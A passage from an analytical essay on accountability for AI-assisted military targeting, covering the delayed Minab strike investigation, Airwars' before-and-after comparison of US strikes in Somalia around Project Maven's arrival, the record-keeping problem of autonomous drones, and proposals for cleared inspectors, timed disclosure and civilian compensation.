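In Minab, unlike in the al-Rawi case, much of the evidence appears to have survived. Officials could find the old entry, the analyst's note and the warnings. One of CNN's sources said they knew within days how the mistake had happened. Yet in early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had not directly accepted blame or released any findings.

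American forces normally assess the results of a strike in stages. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that the first two were complete within a week and indicated American responsibility. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered this by early July. A US official said the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that a body with no part in the strike had to do the work. That is a fair reason, because the DIA oversees both MIDB and MARS and would have been examining its own records.

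Independence does not explain why CENTCOM kept the report that the investigating officer submitted in April. The official said that the failures went back years and needed further study. Other sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them, although commanders still carrying out strikes on Iran might have learned from them. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

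By comparison, the Pentagon published a redacted version of Fogarty's report less than seven weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655. That case was simpler, with one ship and one set of tapes. But the delay over Minab has left outsiders dependent on anonymous officials who choose what to pass on.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, Hindustan Times reports. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding. To convict, a court would have to know what particular officers had seen and understood when they approved the target, and much of that evidence is in CENTCOM's files.

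### Somalia before and after Maven

Without records of individual strikes, researchers can only compare periods. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, compares the periods before and after December 2017. According to Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the software arrived that month at the Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed. Airwars had been recording alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so it could count strikes and reported civilian deaths in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The last row here is calculated from the other figures.

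| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

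These figures do not show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi does not claim that they do. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the "near certainty" standard for strikes there. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without the software.

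The date also doesn't reliably show when Maven was in use, because the special operators in Somalia are said to have disconnected it at first. Looking only at deaths per strike does not solve the problem, because one purpose of Maven was to find more targets faster. If it led to more strikes, some of the deaths from the larger number of strikes were also its effect. The comparison also cannot support the opposite claim, that the software made attacks safer.

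The same information is missing as in the al-Rawi case. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified. A list of the strikes that began with a Maven detection would let researchers compare assisted and unassisted strikes under the same rules. The comparison wouldn't be a controlled experiment, since commanders may have used the software for the harder targets, but the list would remove the largest source of confusion.

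Repeating the analysis today would be harder. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 132 American strikes in Somalia in 2025, a record, and at least 74 more by July 2026. Over the same period, the US military's Africa Command stopped giving complete information after its strikes. Some of its announcements no longer state the area hit or assess casualties.

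### Weapons that destroy their own records

The computers behind the Minab strike were in offices far from the explosion, but a one-way attack drone without a radio link has its log on board when it explodes. This makes it hard even to establish that the drone was acting autonomously.

A United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, that were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not say how it knew which mode the drones had been in, or whether they had killed anyone in that mode. Many newspapers nevertheless described the episode as the first autonomous killing.

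Investigators can examine the wreckage instead. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published a breakdown of a Russian drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The parts included a small Nvidia computer capable of running image-recognition software, but the computer alone doesn't show how the drone used it on a particular flight. It could have compared the ground below with stored pictures to navigate when satellite signals were jammed, or kept the drone pointed at a vehicle that a pilot had already chosen. The drone was an autonomous weapon only if it chose the target itself. If the memory chip survived and investigators could read it, the software on it might show what the drone was built to do. They would also need a record of the flight to learn whether the pilot or the drone chose the target.

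The force that launches such a drone can easily avoid part of this problem by saving the model, its settings and the launch approval before take-off, which requires no radio link. It would then have a record of which attacks it authorised, even if data from the final seconds is lost. The drone could also send one compressed image and a score just before impact, but jamming will often block the transmission, and the signal might help an enemy find the next drone.

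Governments may not want even a limited record, because without one a state accused of letting a machine kill civilians can say that a pilot was in control. A manufacturer looking for customers can also claim more autonomy than its drone has if there is no record. Outsiders cannot disprove either claim by examining a burnt circuit board.

### Secrecy and outside access

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security law, describes two problems in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The workings of AI are hard for anyone to understand, and the public cannot see the workings of the national security agencies that use it. Solving one problem leaves the other, since a perfectly explainable model could stay classified.

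Armed forces have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published threshold would help an enemy with camouflage, and a published image can reveal what a satellite can see. Database errors can also be sensitive. Announcing during the war that the records of fixed sites in Iran were ten years old would have shown the Iranian government which buildings the United States knew least about.

These reasons apply much more to some facts than to others, and they weaken with time. Disclosing whether Maven proposed the car beside al-Rawi would tell an enemy almost nothing two years later. A threshold loses most of its value to an enemy once engineers have retrained the model. Secrecy also has motives other than protection from the enemy. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and CENTCOM had used classification to keep even basic information and planning details from other parts of the armed forces.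 They connected the handling of Minab with an episode a year earlier, when a DIA assessment contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

Inspectors with security clearance could examine the records without publishing them. They would need the right to copy files before anyone could delete them, staff able to rerun a model, and protection from dismissal by the commanders they inspect. Such inspectors could have found out quickly whether Maven displayed a warning about Minab. The public would have to trust the inspectors' account, which is a weakness, but a smaller one than having to trust the unit that carried out the strike.

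Legislators, unlike inspectors, can withhold money, but their access to records depends on their willingness to use that power. Members of Congress asked repeatedly for the Minab investigation and had not received it more than four months after the strike. A law requiring delivery within a fixed time, in classified form if necessary, would spare them from negotiating over each case with the department they oversee. Some members may still prefer not to know, or may defend a president of their own party.

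Brian Hudson's opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) goes further, objecting that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The audit and the accounting are easier to defend than a general pause. By Hudson's account, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending it would have stopped most of the campaign. An enemy could also try to provoke a suspension by putting civilians in danger. A narrower rule would pause strikes only on targets that might share the fault. After Minab, those would have been fixed sites whose records nobody had checked for years.

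Releasing records after a delay is the weakest check during a war, because it corrects nothing until the records come out, but it is the only check that lets outsiders test the official account. It works best when the government sets the release date in advance, since officials can otherwise find reasons to wait. A government could disclose within weeks whether software had proposed a target and whether the data was out of date, and withhold the confidence threshold and test results until it had replaced the model.

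Families could be compensated without waiting for either. Crootof notes that neither international nor American law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war, and she has long argued for a way to compensate them. Such a scheme could pay on proof that a strike had killed someone, without any finding about how the target was chosen. Al-Rawi's brother says the family received only condolences from the US military. The Pentagon could have paid them without declassifying anything about Maven.
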